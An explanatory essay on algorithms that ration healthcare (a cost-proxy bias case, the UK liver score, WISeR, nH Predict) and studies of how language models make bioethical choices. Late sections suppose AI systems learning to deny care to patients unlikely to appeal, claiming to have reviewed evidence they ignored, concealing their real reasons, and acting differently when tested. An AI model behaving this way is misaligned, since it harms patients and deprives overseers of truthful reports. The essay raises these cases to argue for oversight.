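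The researchers then simulated a correction by swapping healthier white patients above the cut-off for sicker black patients below it, until neither group had to be sicker than the other to qualify. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* reports that this raised the black share of automatically selected patients from 17.7% to 46.5%. The researchers also tested a practical fix, which achieved less. In models they trained on the hospital's data, predicting the number of active chronic illnesses instead of cost raised the black share of the top 3% from 14% to 27%.

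The manufacturer confirmed the problem in its own data on 3.7 million patients. Working with the researchers, it tested a version that predicted a mixture of illness and cost, which reduced the excess illness among black patients by 84%. Journalists identified the manufacturer as Optum, part of UnitedHealth Group, the largest US health insurer. In 2024 the federal government issued a rule that required hospitals and insurers receiving federal money to make reasonable efforts by May 2025 to find and reduce discrimination in such tools.

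### A liver score with a five-year horizon

Until 2018, the UK offered livers from dead donors to transplant centres by geographic zone, and each centre chose among its own patients by estimated need (Allen, Taylor and colleagues, *Transplant benefit-based offering of deceased donor livers in the United Kingdom*). NHS Blood and Transplant (NHSBT), which runs organ donation, then introduced a national ranking for most patients. When a liver becomes available, a computer calculates how much each compatible patient would gain from that liver, and the hospital of the patient with the highest score gets the first offer.

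NHSBT defines the Transplant Benefit Score as estimated five-year survival with the transplant minus estimated five-year survival on the waiting list. The score counts days of life:

score = expected days lived in the next five years with this liver − expected days lived in the next five years without it

Nobody can score more than 1,826, the number of days in five years. The table uses invented figures, in years, to show the effect this limit can have.

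| | Patient aged 30 | Patient aged 65 |
|---|---|---|
| Years lived in the next five, without a transplant | 3.5 | 1.5 |
| Years lived in the next five, with a transplant | 4.7 | 4.3 |
| Gain that the score counts | 1.2 | 2.8 |
| Gain over the patient's whole remaining life | 29 | 12 |

The older patient gets the liver, although the younger one would gain more than twice as many years from it. Most recipients live for at least five years after a transplant, so the second row is close to five years for nearly everyone. The ranking therefore depends mainly on who is likely to die soonest without a liver, and older patients tend to have a shorter estimated survival without one, even when their blood tests are similar to those of younger patients.

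Attia, Webb and colleagues (2024), in *Effect of recipient age on prioritisation for liver transplantation in the UK*, modelled the scores of patients assessed at the Edinburgh transplant unit. Patients aged 60 and over typically scored about twice as high as those aged 25 to 49, though their liver disease was about equally severe. The researchers also note that after the score was introduced, a larger share of livers went to older patients, death rates evened out across ages, and fewer people died in the short term while waiting for a transplant.

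Those are real achievements, and a five-year limit has a practical defence, since predictions of survival in 2050 would rest on very little evidence. But choosing the limit is also an ethical decision. A planner who wants to maximise total years of life should count all 29 of the younger patient's years, while someone who thinks everyone at risk of dying this year has an equal claim might accept five. Patients and many doctors would have had trouble discovering that this choice had been made for them through a technical setting.

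The score's treatment of liver cancer looks more like a mistake. In a 2023 letter to *The Lancet*, Attia and several of the same colleagues reported that adding a cancer diagnosis and changing nothing else about a patient could make the formula predict longer survival without a transplant. If that prediction rises from 900 days to 1,200 and the prediction with a transplant stays at 1,600, the patient's score falls from 700 to 400.

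A likely cause is that patients with liver cancer often join the list while their livers still work fairly well, so past records show them surviving longer than patients whose livers are failing. A formula based on those records can wrongly attribute the longer survival to the tumour. Researchers in the 1990s found a similar error in a model that rated pneumonia patients with asthma as low-risk. Those patients had done well because hospitals gave them intensive care.

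NHSBT updated the estimates behind the score on 4 October 2022 but kept the five-year horizon. Attia and colleagues published their study finding the age effect after that update.

### Seven of Stanford's resident doctors

In December 2020, Stanford Medicine in California chose which staff would get its first 5,000 doses of COVID-19 vaccine. It selected only seven of its more than 1,300 residents and fellows, doctors who are still training in a specialty. Many residents and fellows treated COVID-19 patients every day, while some of the senior staff selected were working from home.

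Managers at first blamed a complex algorithm. *MIT Technology Review* obtained it and found a short formula written by people, with no machine learning. The formula gave staff points for age, with extra points for those under 25 or 65 and older, and points if infections were common in their job and department. It gave no points for treating COVID-19 patients. Most residents are in their late twenties or early thirties, so they earned few points for age and no extra points. They also move between departments, so the formula had no fixed department whose infection rate it could use.

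Each part of the formula is easy to defend, since older people were more likely to die of COVID-19 and a department with many infections is probably a dangerous place to work. Together, the parts put residents at the back of the queue, and could have done so without anyone intending it. A manager could have found the problem in a few minutes by counting how many people in each job had made the list. The residents' representatives alleged that leaders learned of the problem several days before the announcement and went ahead anyway.

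Residents protested in the hospital on 18 December, and Stanford apologised and changed the plan. This was by far the fastest correction of any case here. The residents worked in one building, knew one another and could see who had a place on the list. A 30-year-old waiting for a liver can't tell that a 65-year-old was offered one, and no one writes to patients to explain that a nurse won't be phoning them.

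### How Medicare's contractors earn money

Traditional Medicare, which the government runs directly, rarely makes doctors ask permission before treating a patient. The Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction (WISeR) programme changed that on 1 January 2026 for more than a dozen procedures in Arizona, New Jersey, Ohio, Oklahoma, Texas and Washington. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group that sued the government for the programme's records, cites an estimate that WISeR could affect up to 6.4 million people.

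The doctor uploads the patient's notes, and a private contractor uses AI to compare them with Medicare's rules for that treatment. The software can help approve a request quickly, but a licensed clinician has to review every denial.

Officials have a reasonable case for checking these treatments. *AI is now deciding who gets healthcare in 6 US states* (Knowles, 2026) cites an official estimate that Medicare spent up to $5.8 billion in 2022 on services with minimal benefit. One procedure on the list is a "clean-out" operation for arthritic knees, which worked no better than a sham operation in a trial published in 2002. Refusing to pay for it may protect patients as well as save money.

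CMS, the agency that runs Medicare, pays WISeR contractors a share of what Medicare would have spent on the treatments they turn down, an unusual arrangement set out in its *WISeR Model Payment Methodology*. To calculate the payment, CMS starts with the treatment's average cost in the region, then applies a discount, a payment rate and an adjustment for the quality of the contractor's work. According to EFF, the share can reach 20%. EFF's analysis of the released records found that low quality scores cut payments by only 5–10%.

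Leaving the discount aside, a contractor at the top rate earns $200 for denying a $1,000 injection if the denial stands, or $180 with the largest quality penalty. It earns nothing for an approval.

CMS replies that the rules discourage wrong denials. Doctors can resubmit a request as often as they like, and the contractor must pay for each new review. The contractor gets at most one payment per patient for a given treatment, and loses it if the patient wins in the end. CMS also audits decisions and can terminate a contract. These rules remove most of the profit from a wrong denial that somebody successfully challenges. But the contractor still earns as much from a wrong denial as from a right one if the patient gives up and no auditor notices.

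People are likely to give up because the formal appeal is hard to use. The law firm DLA Piper (2026) explains that an appeal is available only after the provider has performed the service and submitted a claim. If a hospital won't perform the service because it might not be paid, the patient has nothing to appeal, and the only option left is to ask the same contractor again.

Michael Edgerly, a 78-year-old retired mailman in Washington state, got his injection this way. The contractor denied it on 4 March and approved it on 30 March, more than seven weeks after the first request. While he waited, he could not drive, and he cancelled an anniversary cruise. Knowles describes another Washington patient, aged 83, whose doctors submitted three requests and were denied each time.

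### What the WISeR records show

The records EFF obtained came out in two batches. *New Records Reveal Problems with Medicare’s AI Prior Authorization Experiment* (Cohen, 2026) introduced the first, and *New Records Obtained by EFF Expose More Problems with Medicare’s AI Experiment* (Cohen and Guariglia, 2026) introduced the second. EFF concludes that the programme caused widespread delays, denials and reports of patient harm. EFF opposes the programme, but much of its evidence consists of letters from CMS itself.

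In *AI Companies Stand to Gain From Medicare Savings*, Newsweek's Hanson reviewed the letters. By early February the New Jersey contractor had 459 cases waiting for a decision letter, some for 23 days, although it had agreed to decide within three. At the end of February CMS learned that the Arizona contractor had sent no decision letters at all. In Ohio, the website for submitting requests had not opened even by its extended opening date. The two companies whose replies are public mostly blamed a rushed start and said they had since fixed most of the problems.

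The evidence about waiting times in Washington state conflicts. In April, Senator Maria Cantwell's office published a survey of 16 hospitals, in *New Medicare Scheme Uses AI and New Prior Authorization Requirement*, which found that procedures that used to take about two weeks were taking four to eight weeks and that one hospital group waited 15 to 20 days for an answer. Virtix Health, in *Advancing Appropriate Care Under the WISeR Model*, reports that most of its decisions there take less than 2.5 days. None of these sources is neutral, since Cantwell is a Democrat who opposes the programme, hospitals earn money from the procedures, and Virtix earns money from denials. CMS has more reason to defend the programme than to attack it, but HEALTH CARE un-covered's *CMS Slaps Its Own A.I. Contractor in Controversial WISeR Program* reports that CMS found Virtix had missed the deadlines and ordered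 a plan to correct this. *His Back Injection Entered Original Medicare’s New AI Review* (Terzo, 2026) describes one case in which the wait was 83 days.

Nobody has published a good figure for how often the contractors are wrong. EFF found that two companies denied more than 20,000 requests in the first three months, but a count of denials means little without the number of requests and a check on whether the denials were right. Journalists working on Think Global Health's *AI-Driven Pilot Program Delays Access to Care for Americans* asked about denial rates, and two contractors referred them to CMS.

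PYMNTS's *Medicare Tests AI Prior Authorization in Six States* reports that in Texas, about 62% of requests are approved on first submission, and 84% after the contractor's doctors review them. The doctors therefore approve 22 of every 38 requests that don't pass at first. An AI that issued denials on its own would have turned away many patients whom those doctors thought eligible. It isn't clear whether the 16% left unapproved is too high or too low, because officials chose these treatments for being prone to overuse.

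As Hanson points out, the letters also don't show that anyone permanently lost care they needed. They cover the first three months of a programme that should run until the end of 2031.

In May the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, concluded that the notice launching WISeR "effectively transfers decision-making authority" to the contractors for some claims. GAO decided the notice was a rule that CMS should have submitted to Congress before it took effect. In July the Senate voted 46–50 against taking up a repeal, and the programme continues.

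### The lawsuit over nH Predict

Many older Americans get their Medicare benefits through private plans, known as Medicare Advantage. Insurers have used algorithms in these plans for years. The best-known dispute is over nH Predict, a program that UnitedHealth's subsidiary naviHealth uses for patients recovering in nursing homes. The program estimates how many days a patient will need to stay by comparing the patient with records of about six million others.

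*No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn’t New* (Potter, 2026) recounts the case of Gene Lokken, who broke his leg and ankle at 91. UnitedHealth paid for about 19 days of rehabilitation and then stopped. His family paid for nearly a year of care until he died, and his estate is now the lead plaintiff in a lawsuit that began in November 2023. The plaintiffs allege that the company let an algorithm, nH Predict, make decisions that it had promised in its contracts to leave to clinical staff and doctors.

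The company denies this. UnitedHealth Group's *Defendants’ Memorandum in Opposition to Plaintiffs’ Motion to Compel Discovery Responses* (2026) describes nH Predict as a planning tool that helps families prepare for a patient's return home. According to the memorandum, around 2,000 nurses, therapists and other care coordinators can approve care but not deny it. They send doubtful cases to about 122 doctors, who apply Medicare's criteria to each patient without relying on nH Predict.

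| Claim | Basis | Status |
|---|---|---|
| nH Predict took the place of doctors in denials | The lawsuit | UnitedHealth denies it, and no court has decided |
| Patients who appeal win about 90% of the time | The lawsuit | Allegation |
| Staff had to keep stays within 1% of the predicted length in 2023 | Internal documents that journalists obtained | Press report |
| UnitedHealth's denial rate for care after hospital more than doubled | A Senate investigation in 2024 | Official finding, but it does not isolate the software's effect |

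Senate investigators found that UnitedHealth's denial rate rose from about 11% in 2020 to about 23% in 2022. The company had handed the reviews to naviHealth in July 2019. That change brought new staff and procedures as well as new software, so the timing doesn't show which of them caused the rise.

The software could also influence coverage decisions without making them. UnitedHealth says coordinators use nH Predict to help choose when to next review whether a patient still qualifies. If the program predicts 17 days, someone may consider ending coverage on day 17, while a patient with a longer prediction would not face that review until later. A target of staying within 1% of the prediction, which is less than five hours on a 20-day stay, would add a lot of pressure.

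The lawsuit may end without settling whether the predictions were good, because the surviving claims concern only whether UnitedHealth kept the promises in its insurance documents. In March 2026 the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota ordered the company to hand over documents about how it developed, used and oversaw nH Predict, but not the program's data, rules or source code (*Order on Motion to Compel Discovery*, 2026). In August the case had not reached trial, and the two sides were arguing over a late defence (*Plaintiffs’ Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Defendants’ Motion*, 2026).

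### Why successful appeals don't give an error rate

Press reports often describe nH Predict as having a 90% error rate. The plaintiffs' figures don't support this, because they also allege that only about 0.2% of patients appeal. Multiplying the two gives:

share of all denials that patients overturn = 0.002 × 0.9 = 0.18%

The other 99.8% of denials might be almost all right or almost all wrong. People with strong cases are probably more likely to appeal, which would make 90% too high an estimate for all denials. But very ill people may be less likely to appeal, even with strong cases. Some appeals also succeed only because the doctor sends better paperwork.

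The range of possible error rates is a little narrower for Medicare Advantage as a whole. Potter reports that these plans denied 3.2 million requests in 2023, that patients appealed about 12% of the denials, and that more than 80% of those appeals succeeded. Appeals therefore overturned about 10% of all denials, and the share that were wrong could be anywhere from 10% to 98%, depending on how many of the unappealed denials were wrong.

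A random sample of denials gives a much better estimate of how many are wrong. In 2022 the health department's inspector general published a review of randomly chosen Medicare Advantage denials from one week in 2019. It found that 13% of the denied requests for advance approval had met Medicare's rules. That is far below 90%, but at 3.2 million denials a year it would still mean over 400,000 wrong refusals. CMS could publish the same kind of audit for WISeR.

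### Human rationing is biased too

A defender of algorithms can reply that these patients would not have done well under human judgement either, and there is good evidence for this. In 1962 a Seattle hospital had far too few dialysis machines for the patients with kidney failure, so it asked a committee of local citizens to choose who would live. The members considered income, marital status, education and churchgoing. They met in private and used no formula that anyone could test.

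The study of the cost algorithm allows a more direct comparison, because doctors there made the final decision about who joined the programme. Black patients made up about 19% of those who enrolled. The figure would have been about 18% if patients had been selected purely by predicted cost, and about 27% if they had been selected by predicted illness. So the doctors corrected a small part of the bias, and changing what the software predicted would have corrected much more.

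Software can also help detect pain that doctors have overlooked. Black patients in the US report more knee pain than white patients, even when doctors grade their X-rays as equally severe. In a 2021 study in *Nature Medicine*, Emma Pierson, Obermeyer and others trained a model to predict pain from knee X-rays, using patients' own reports as the target instead of doctors' opinions or medical bills. The doctors' grades accounted for 9% of the racial gap in pain and the model's predictions for 43%, because the model detected physical signs of pain that the standard grading missed.

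In principle, algorithms are easier to inspect than people. A researcher can run the liver formula twice on the same patient, once with cancer and once without, which nobody can do with a surgeon. In practice, inspection depends on who has access, and a secret algorithm can be as hard to check as the Seattle committee. Obermeyer and colleagues worked with a hospital's full records, while researchers studying WISeR have had to rely on a lawsuit, and the plaintiffs in Minnesota will not see nH Predict's code.

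One advantage of human judgement is that doctors make different mistakes, so a patient whom one dismisses can see another. If a national formula ranks a patient too low, that ranking applies at every hospital. An AI that ran the whole health system would make this problem worse unless it allowed independent second opinions.

### Which faults greater intelligence would remove

| Fault | Example | Would a more capable AI remove it? |
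|---|---|---|
| Implausible prediction | Cancer raising predicted survival | Almost certainly |
| Missing information | Residents with no fixed department | Often, if it could ask someone |
| Wrong proxy | Cost in place of illness | It would notice, but its owner would have to want the change |
| Short horizon | Five years of survival after a transplant | It could predict further ahead, but people would still have to choose how far to count |
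| Payment for denials | WISeR | No |
| No usable appeal | WISeR | No |

Any competent doctor could have spotted the first two faults, as could many of today's AI models. A superintelligence would presumably test its own rule on every group of staff before publishing a list. It could also test other people's rules, which would be a large benefit and require no authority over patients.

The wrong proxy is a harder case because hospitals and insurers had their own reasons to care about cost. They pay for care or try to control spending on it, and they can save the most on patients who will cost a lot. An AI might report that cost was a poor measure of need, and its owner might still want it to predict cost.

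Payment for denials could become more harmful as the AI improved. In the earlier example of the $1,000 injection, a contractor earns $200 for a wrongful denial that stands. Refusing a patient who has an 80% chance of getting the denial reversed is therefore worth $40 on average, while refusing one who has a 5% chance is worth $190. A system that learned to maximise this income would direct its wrong denials at people who are unlikely to fight back, such as those who live alone, have dementia or speak little English. It could do this without being told to if it accurately predicted who gives up. Nothing in the WISeR records shows a contractor doing this.

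The same problem existed before AI. DLA Piper notes that CMS once paid auditors a contingency fee, and that the resulting denials led to a large backlog of appeals. CMS could weaken the incentive by paying WISeR contractors for the cost of their reviews, as it already pays the companies that process ordinary Medicare claims. Public ownership would not automatically remove the incentive, because a finance ministry that judged an AI by how much money it saved would give the AI a similar reason to refuse care.

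An appeal is useful only if someone other than the original decision-maker hears it, in time for treatment to help. A superintelligence could make appeals much easier by writing one for every patient it refused. But if it also judged the appeals, a patient it had misunderstood would depend on it to find its own mistake. And if it controlled the health records, outside auditors would need its cooperation to check whether it had found the mistake.

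## Experiments on how AI models make bioethical decisions

A health service's rules can't settle every case in advance, so an AI running the service would sometimes have to make ethical judgments. Researchers study how language models make such judgments by giving them short written cases and asking for a decision. In one case two patients need the same kidney, and in another a psychiatric patient wants to go home but the hospital could detain him. They compare the models' answers with people's, or change a detail of the case and ask again.

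Five recent studies cover consent, end-of-life care, choices between patients and questions that go to hospital ethics committees. *Who Gets the Kidney?* (Dickerson, Hosseini and colleagues, 2025) and *The Judgment-Consequence Gap* (Hosseini, Khanna and Pierce, 2026) are about kidney transplants. *Do Language Models Share Your Doctor's Priorities?* (Chandak, Alkin and colleagues, 2026) ranges from palliative care to psychiatry. *Rare Diseases, Common Dilemmas* (Zhao, Han and colleagues, 2026) includes decisions about very expensive drugs, and *Variation in Medical Ethics Recommendations Across Large Language Models* (Mitsuyama, Watanabe and colleagues, 2026) includes research ethics and public health policy.

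| Study | Models | Cases | Human comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dickerson and colleagues | 9 | Pairs of kidney patients who differ in age, drinking, health or dependents | People who faced the same choices in earlier studies |
| Hosseini and colleagues | 12, seven of them with reasoning on and off | Pairs of patients, one with an unhealthy habit | People in an earlier study |
| Chandak and colleagues | 12 | 50 clinical dilemmas | 25 US doctors |
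| Zhao and colleagues | 11 | 208 rare-disease dilemmas | None |
| Mitsuyama and colleagues | 5 | 60 yes-or-no ethics questions | None |

All five tested models older than the strongest ones available in December 2026.

### Blame and the choice between kidney patients

Hosseini and colleagues asked people and AI models how to allocate one kidney between two patients. Patient A had no unhealthy habits. Patient B had drunk heavily, smoked or taken drugs, but had since stopped. About 68% of people gave the kidney to Patient A, and most of the rest preferred to decide at random. Most models chose to decide at random nearly every time. Models with reasoning turned on, which work through a problem in writing before answering, picked Patient A only 9% of the time, compared with 25% for the others.

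The models assigned Patient B some blame. In a related test, they rated such patients' responsibility for their habits at 4.43 out of 5, almost the same as people's 4.42. But they rated deciding on that basis as more unfair than people did, at 5.6 out of 7 compared with 3.9. Turning reasoning on made most models assign the patient more blame, yet if anything it moved their choices further from the public's. A more intelligent AI may therefore still disagree with the public about who should get a kidney.

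The models seem to have been more careful than people in one respect. Some versions of the case stated that Patient B had no way of knowing the habit was dangerous. People's answers hardly changed, but the models counted the habit against Patient B much less. Without reasoning, they chose Patient A 37% of the time when Patient B had known the risk and 13% of the time when Patient B could not have known.

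By contrast, Dickerson and colleagues found that their models rarely flipped a coin to choose between patients, even when they could. Hosseini and colleagues attribute the difference to the cases. The two patients in their own study differed only in the habit, which the models refused to consider, while patients in the earlier study often differed in ways the models were willing to consider. Real patients nearly always differ in age or health, so an AI that favours lotteries for otherwise identical patients might seldom hold one in a hospital.

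The models in the earlier study also combined several considerations more rigidly than people did. People generally put age before drinking, but they might choose a 70-year-old over a 30-year-old who drank heavily and had had cancer. Two DeepSeek models always chose the younger patient. Gemini 2.0 Flash and Llama 3.3 always chose the lighter drinker, whatever the patients' ages and health.

Training can bring models' choices closer to people's. Dickerson and colleagues trained four small models on 3,960 decisions by 132 people, then tested them on other decisions by the same people. The best model's accuracy rose from 58% to 77%, about the same as that of a decision tree, a much simpler program that decides by checking a series of facts about the patients. The trained models also learned to flip coins, as people sometimes did, but more than 60% of their coin flips were in cases where the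 person had made a definite choice.

### Cases that divide doctors

Chandak and colleagues used 50 dilemmas in which both options were medically reasonable. In 24 of them, neither option won more than 70% of the doctors' votes. The researchers put each case to each model ten times, and a typical model gave the same answer at least nine times in 82% of the cases. Models were no more likely to vary their answers on cases that divided the doctors than on the others.

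Suppose 100,000 patients a year face a decision on which doctors split 55 to 45. With human doctors, 45,000 patients would get the less popular recommendation. If one model advised all the patients, nearly all 100,000 would get the same recommendation. Care would no longer depend unfairly on which doctor is on duty. But the best choice often depends on what the patient cares about, and in those cases patients with different values should get different advice.

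Chandak and colleagues also estimated how much weight each model gave to four principles of medical ethics, which are respecting the patient's wishes (autonomy), doing good, avoiding harm, and justice. A model gets a high weight for autonomy if it keeps choosing the option that respects the patient's wishes at the expense of the other principles. Eight of the 12 models fell within the range of the individual doctors. The other four, GPT 5.2, Grok 4, Kimi K2 and Perplexity's Sonar Pro, gave autonomy 6% to 13% of the total weight, while the doctors as a group gave it 44%.

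These weights depend on a judgement about which principles each option serves. When other doctors relabelled the options, the principle with the most weight changed for half of the models. The ranking of the models by distance from the doctors changed much less. The finding that GPT 5.2 differed from these doctors is therefore more reliable than the finding that it gave little weight to autonomy.

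In the rare-disease cases, all 11 models chose justice more often than any other principle, in 57% to 70% of the cases where it was an option. The models mostly favoured equal distribution and less often gave priority to the patients with the greatest need. This could work against a child whose only effective treatment costs $2 million, because an AI that divided money equally would never buy it.

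Zhao and colleagues also report that models favoured justice when a committee was deciding and autonomy when an individual was. For the GPT models, the odds of choosing autonomy were 5.7 times as high with an individual deciding. But the researchers compared different cases instead of changing only the decision-maker within the same case, and nearly all the cases involving justice had a committee. Differences between the cases could therefore explain much of the pattern.

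### Changing only the patient's social details

According to *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare*, a 2025 study in *Nature Medicine* by Omar and colleagues gave nine models 1,000 emergency department cases, each in 32 versions with the same medical facts but different social details. The models produced more than 1.7 million answers.

Models recommended urgent care, invasive procedures or mental health assessments more often for patients labelled as Black, homeless or LGBTQIA+. They recommended mental health assessments about six to seven times as often for LGBTQIA+ groups as for other groups. They also recommended advanced imaging more often for high-income patients than for low- and middle-income patients. These patterns appeared in all nine models, and neither clinical reasoning nor guidelines justified them.

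The patients were medically identical, which is strong evidence that the labels caused the differences. The bias here came from stating the patient's group, whereas the American algorithm that used cost as a proxy for need was biased even though race was not an input. Extra care is not always a benefit, since invasive procedures carry risks and needless assessments take psychiatrists' time away from people who are mentally ill.

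Hospitals could remove social details from patients' notes before an AI reads them, but some of those details affect treatment. For example, a doctor needs to know that a patient is homeless before prescribing insulin that needs refrigeration. The biases also vary between models. *Potential to perpetuate social biases in health care* (2025) tested three Chinese models and found that Qwen recommended less pain medication for women and more transfers for uninsured patients. A health service would therefore have to repeat this kind of test on the model it planned to use, with the groups in its own population.

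### Inferring how a model values lives

A global health system would also have to weigh people in different countries against one another. *Utility Engineering* (2025), by Mazeika and colleagues, infers from many simple choices how models would do this.

Each question offers two outcomes, such as saving a certain number of people in one country or a different number in another, and the model has to answer "A" or "B". The researchers ask each question in both orders, in case the model favours whichever option comes first. They then give every outcome a score, chosen so that the scores predict the answers as well as possible:

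chance of preferring x to y = Φ((μx − μy) / √(σx² + σy²))

Here μ is an outcome's average score, σ is how much the score varies, and Φ is the cumulative standard normal curve, which converts the gap between two average scores into a probability. Equal averages give a 50% chance, and a gap as large as the square root in the formula gives 84%.

For each country, the researchers then fit a curve that relates the score to the number of lives, N:

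score = a × ln(N) + b

An exchange rate is the ratio of lives at which two countries' scores are equal. If a is the same for both countries, one life in the second is worth this many in the first:

e^((b₂ − b₁)/a)

If a is 1 and b is 2.3 higher for Japan than for the United States, one Japanese life is worth e^2.3, or about 10, American lives, which is roughly the rate the paper reports for GPT-4o. The paper also found that GPT-4o valued its own wellbeing above that of a middle-class American.

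The formula can make a modest preference look enormous. If a were 0.5 instead of 1, the same gap of 2.3 would produce an exchange rate of about 100. A low value of a means that the number of people saved has little effect on the model's choices, and this alone can make the model seem to value nationalities very unequally. Such insensitivity to numbers would be a serious fault in a health system's manager, but it is different from prejudice.

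Critics also object that the answers depend on the wording. The prompt describes the options as "observations about the state of the world", and the model must choose which implied state it would prefer. A model might therefore choose whichever observation would be better news. Learning that people in a poor country had received treatment might suggest wider progress there, but that wouldn't be a reason to give them the only dose of a drug. The model also can't answer that the lives are equally valuable. Presenting the options in both orders cancels out a tendency to choose "A", but any other slight preference still affects the score.

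The effect of wording seems to depend on the task. *Knowing But Not Doing* (2026) compared five phrasings of each prompt. Models' scores on a questionnaire about values varied by 9.3%, while their decisions in concrete scenarios varied by 2.5%. The exchange rates come from general preferences, so a better test would ask models for real allocation decisions and change only the patients' nationality, as Omar and colleagues did with other social details.

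The problem persists in newer models. An informal replication with a similar method found only one model that treated people of different races and sexes roughly equally, though the replication probably shares many of the original's weaknesses. *A Global View of How LLMs Value Human Time* (2026) asked models how much compensation people should get for a one-hour delay. The answers varied by country, and some models were much more sensitive to wording than others. Paying more where wages are higher can be reasonable for a late train, but an AI that allocated vaccines the same way would send them to rich countries first.

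*Utility Engineering* also found that larger models' scores were more alike, perhaps because companies train them on much of the same text. If so, a second opinion from another company's model would be less independent than it looked. The evidence from medical cases is more encouraging. Chandak and colleagues found no significant difference between how much priorities varied among their models and how much they varied among their doctors, and Mitsuyama and colleagues found that pairs of models agreed on 79% of cases on average.

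### Predicting what a patient would have wanted

Some ethical decisions depend mainly on a fact about one person. If a patient is unconscious and left no instructions, a relative usually has to decide. In many countries, the relative should choose what the patient would have chosen. *Paediatric Preference Prediction* (2026) explains this standard, called substituted judgment.

A review published in 2006 found that relatives predicted patients' wishes correctly about 68% of the time, and *Artificial intelligence and medical futility* (2026) describes them as no more reliable than chance. Many relatives also find the responsibility of deciding for the patient very distressing.

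In 2014 the bioethicists Annette Rid and David Wendler proposed a statistical alternative. Researchers would survey many people about hypothetical treatments, then predict a patient's choice from characteristics such as age, religion and education. *From inferring preferences to enabling choice* (2026) traces the idea back to 2007. Critics objected that this treats the patient as a member of a group, when a devout 80-year-old might want something quite different from what most devout 80-year-olds want.

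Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2026), in *The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction*, defend a personalised version, which would be a language model trained further on a patient's own material, such as emails, posts and medical records, to predict that person's choice. They have not finished building one. Researchers who had criticised the idea built a similar prototype with other methods, and its predictions were right up to 70.6% of the time, about as often as relatives' predictions or slightly more often.

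Marchegiani (2026), in *P4s Are Either Unhelpful or Unnecessary*, argues that such a model can't do what its supporters want. If the patient once wrote that she would never want to live on a ventilator, her family should read her statement itself, along with its date and context. If she wrote nothing relevant, the model will fill the gap with patterns drawn from other people and may present them in her voice. Marchegiani proposes a search tool that finds the patient's own statements and shows them word for word.

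The search tool would be better whenever the patient has left a clear statement. Many patients probably leave only weak clues, such as a hundred remarks about independence, hospitals and being a burden. A model might combine these more accurately than a tired relative could in one night. But the family would find it hard to tell whether the prediction came from the patient's own remarks or from other people's, so the model would need to show which remarks had influenced it.

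Either kind of prediction is also hard to test. Researchers can ask healthy people about hypothetical illnesses and check whether the model predicts their answers, but people change their minds. *Artificial intelligence and medical futility* cites a review in which about 30% of patients changed their end-of-life preferences unpredictably. A prediction that matched a patient's wishes last year could be wrong today, whether it came from a model or from her husband.

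Earp and colleagues mention a suggestion that avoids much of this difficulty. The model could draft instructions while the patient is still well, and she could correct and approve them. The decision would then be her own, and the AI would only have helped her write it down.

If one AI ran a health system, the AI that predicted a dying patient would refuse intensive care might also be responsible for saving money on that care, and the patient could not contradict the prediction. The prediction should therefore come from a separate system that is not responsible for the budget.

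### Small error rates and millions of decisions

An AI that ran a health service would make so many decisions that even rare mistakes would affect many people. If it made ten million simple decisions a year and got 97% of them right, it would get 300,000 wrong. A patient whose care depended on five such decisions would have about a 14% chance of at least one mistake, if the errors were independent.

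How easily a health service could reduce mistakes depends on the kind of error. If each answer has an independent 3% chance of being wrong, the service could ask each question three times and take the majority answer, which would reduce the errors from 300,000 to about 26,000.

Asking the AI the same question again would not help if it always misread a certain kind of form. Suppose officials tested 1,000 kinds of decision once each and approved the 970 that the AI got right. If only 900 were reliable under every variation, 70 of the approved kinds could fail later. The officials would need to test each kind several times, with small changes to the forms and cases.

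People often disagree about the right answer to an ethical question, but two patients in the same situation should still get the same decision. Chandak and colleagues tested three models by rewording their cases without changing the ethical content. On average, rewording changed fewer than 9% of decisions, compared with 3% when the researchers asked again with the same wording. In a million such cases, rewording could change tens of thousands of decisions, so a patient's care might depend on who wrote the notes.

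Reversing the ethical content changed 23% of the models' decisions. Where a decision stayed the same, other facts in the case may still have supported it, or the models may have given too little weight to what had changed.

A model's stated confidence is a poor predictor of whether it will repeat its answer. When Mitsuyama and colleagues asked each question three times, Gemini 2.5 Pro typically reported 95% confidence but changed its answer in 6 of the 60 cases. Consistency is not a sign of good judgment either. Llama-3-8B, a small model, never changed its answer, but it answered yes to only 17% of the proposed actions, compared with 39% to 44% for the other models.

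### Whether stated reasons are the real ones

Patients and courts would want to know why an AI had made a decision. In the kidney study, many models wrote that Patient B was responsible for the illness and then cited fairness as the reason to choose at random. Hosseini and colleagues take this as evidence that the models set blame aside deliberately. This interpretation fits the models' other answers, but a model's written reason can leave out what produced its choice.

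Other research that Chandak and colleagues cite found that models' choices can conflict with their stated values, as doctors' choices can. In a health service, an AI that handled appeals might copy the original decision without reading the patient's new evidence, and then write a page about the patient's history as if it had reviewed the case.

Punishing an AI for giving unwelcome reasons could make the problem worse. If a regulator punished it whenever an explanation mentioned cost or disability, the AI might learn to stop mentioning them while still using them to decide.

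Balanced explanations can also be misleading. The models that Chandak and colleagues tested usually discussed principles in favour of each option, but they chose the same option almost every time they were asked the same question. A patient who read one of these explanations might wrongly think the decision had been close.

A more dependable check is to change a fact and see whether the decision changes, as in the test that exposed how the liver score treated cancer. If an AI cites a patient's weak heart as its reason for refusing an operation, but still refuses when the record shows a healthy heart, the weak heart was not the whole reason. This test requires access to the system but does not depend on the AI's honesty, unless the AI can recognise the test and behave differently.

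### Is agreement with people a sign of moral competence?

Most of these studies can show how models' choices differ from people's, but not which choices are right. One reason to use people as the standard is that nobody has a better one. People also usually judge well when a case is clear. In kidney cases where one patient was the better candidate in every respect, typically more than 90% of people chose that patient, and so did the models. A model that failed such cases would be unfit to allocate organs.

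Agreement is weaker evidence in difficult cases, partly because people disagree with one another. Most members of the public gave the kidney to the patient without the unhealthy habit, but someone who thinks every patient deserves an equal chance would say the models chose better. *Do LLMs Have Values?* (2026) found that leading models' values cluster at one extreme of the human range, the one people are most likely to endorse publicly. A model could therefore satisfy an ethics panel and still make decisions far from what most people want.

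Surveys may also be a less reliable standard than they used to be, because some responses are now written with AI. *A Scalable Approach to Evaluating Moral Sensitivity in LLMs* (Kilov, Yanik Guyot et al., 2026) cites a study in which AI had helped to write up to 45% of survey submissions. If that happened in a survey about kidneys, a model whose answers matched the results would partly be matching the output of other models.

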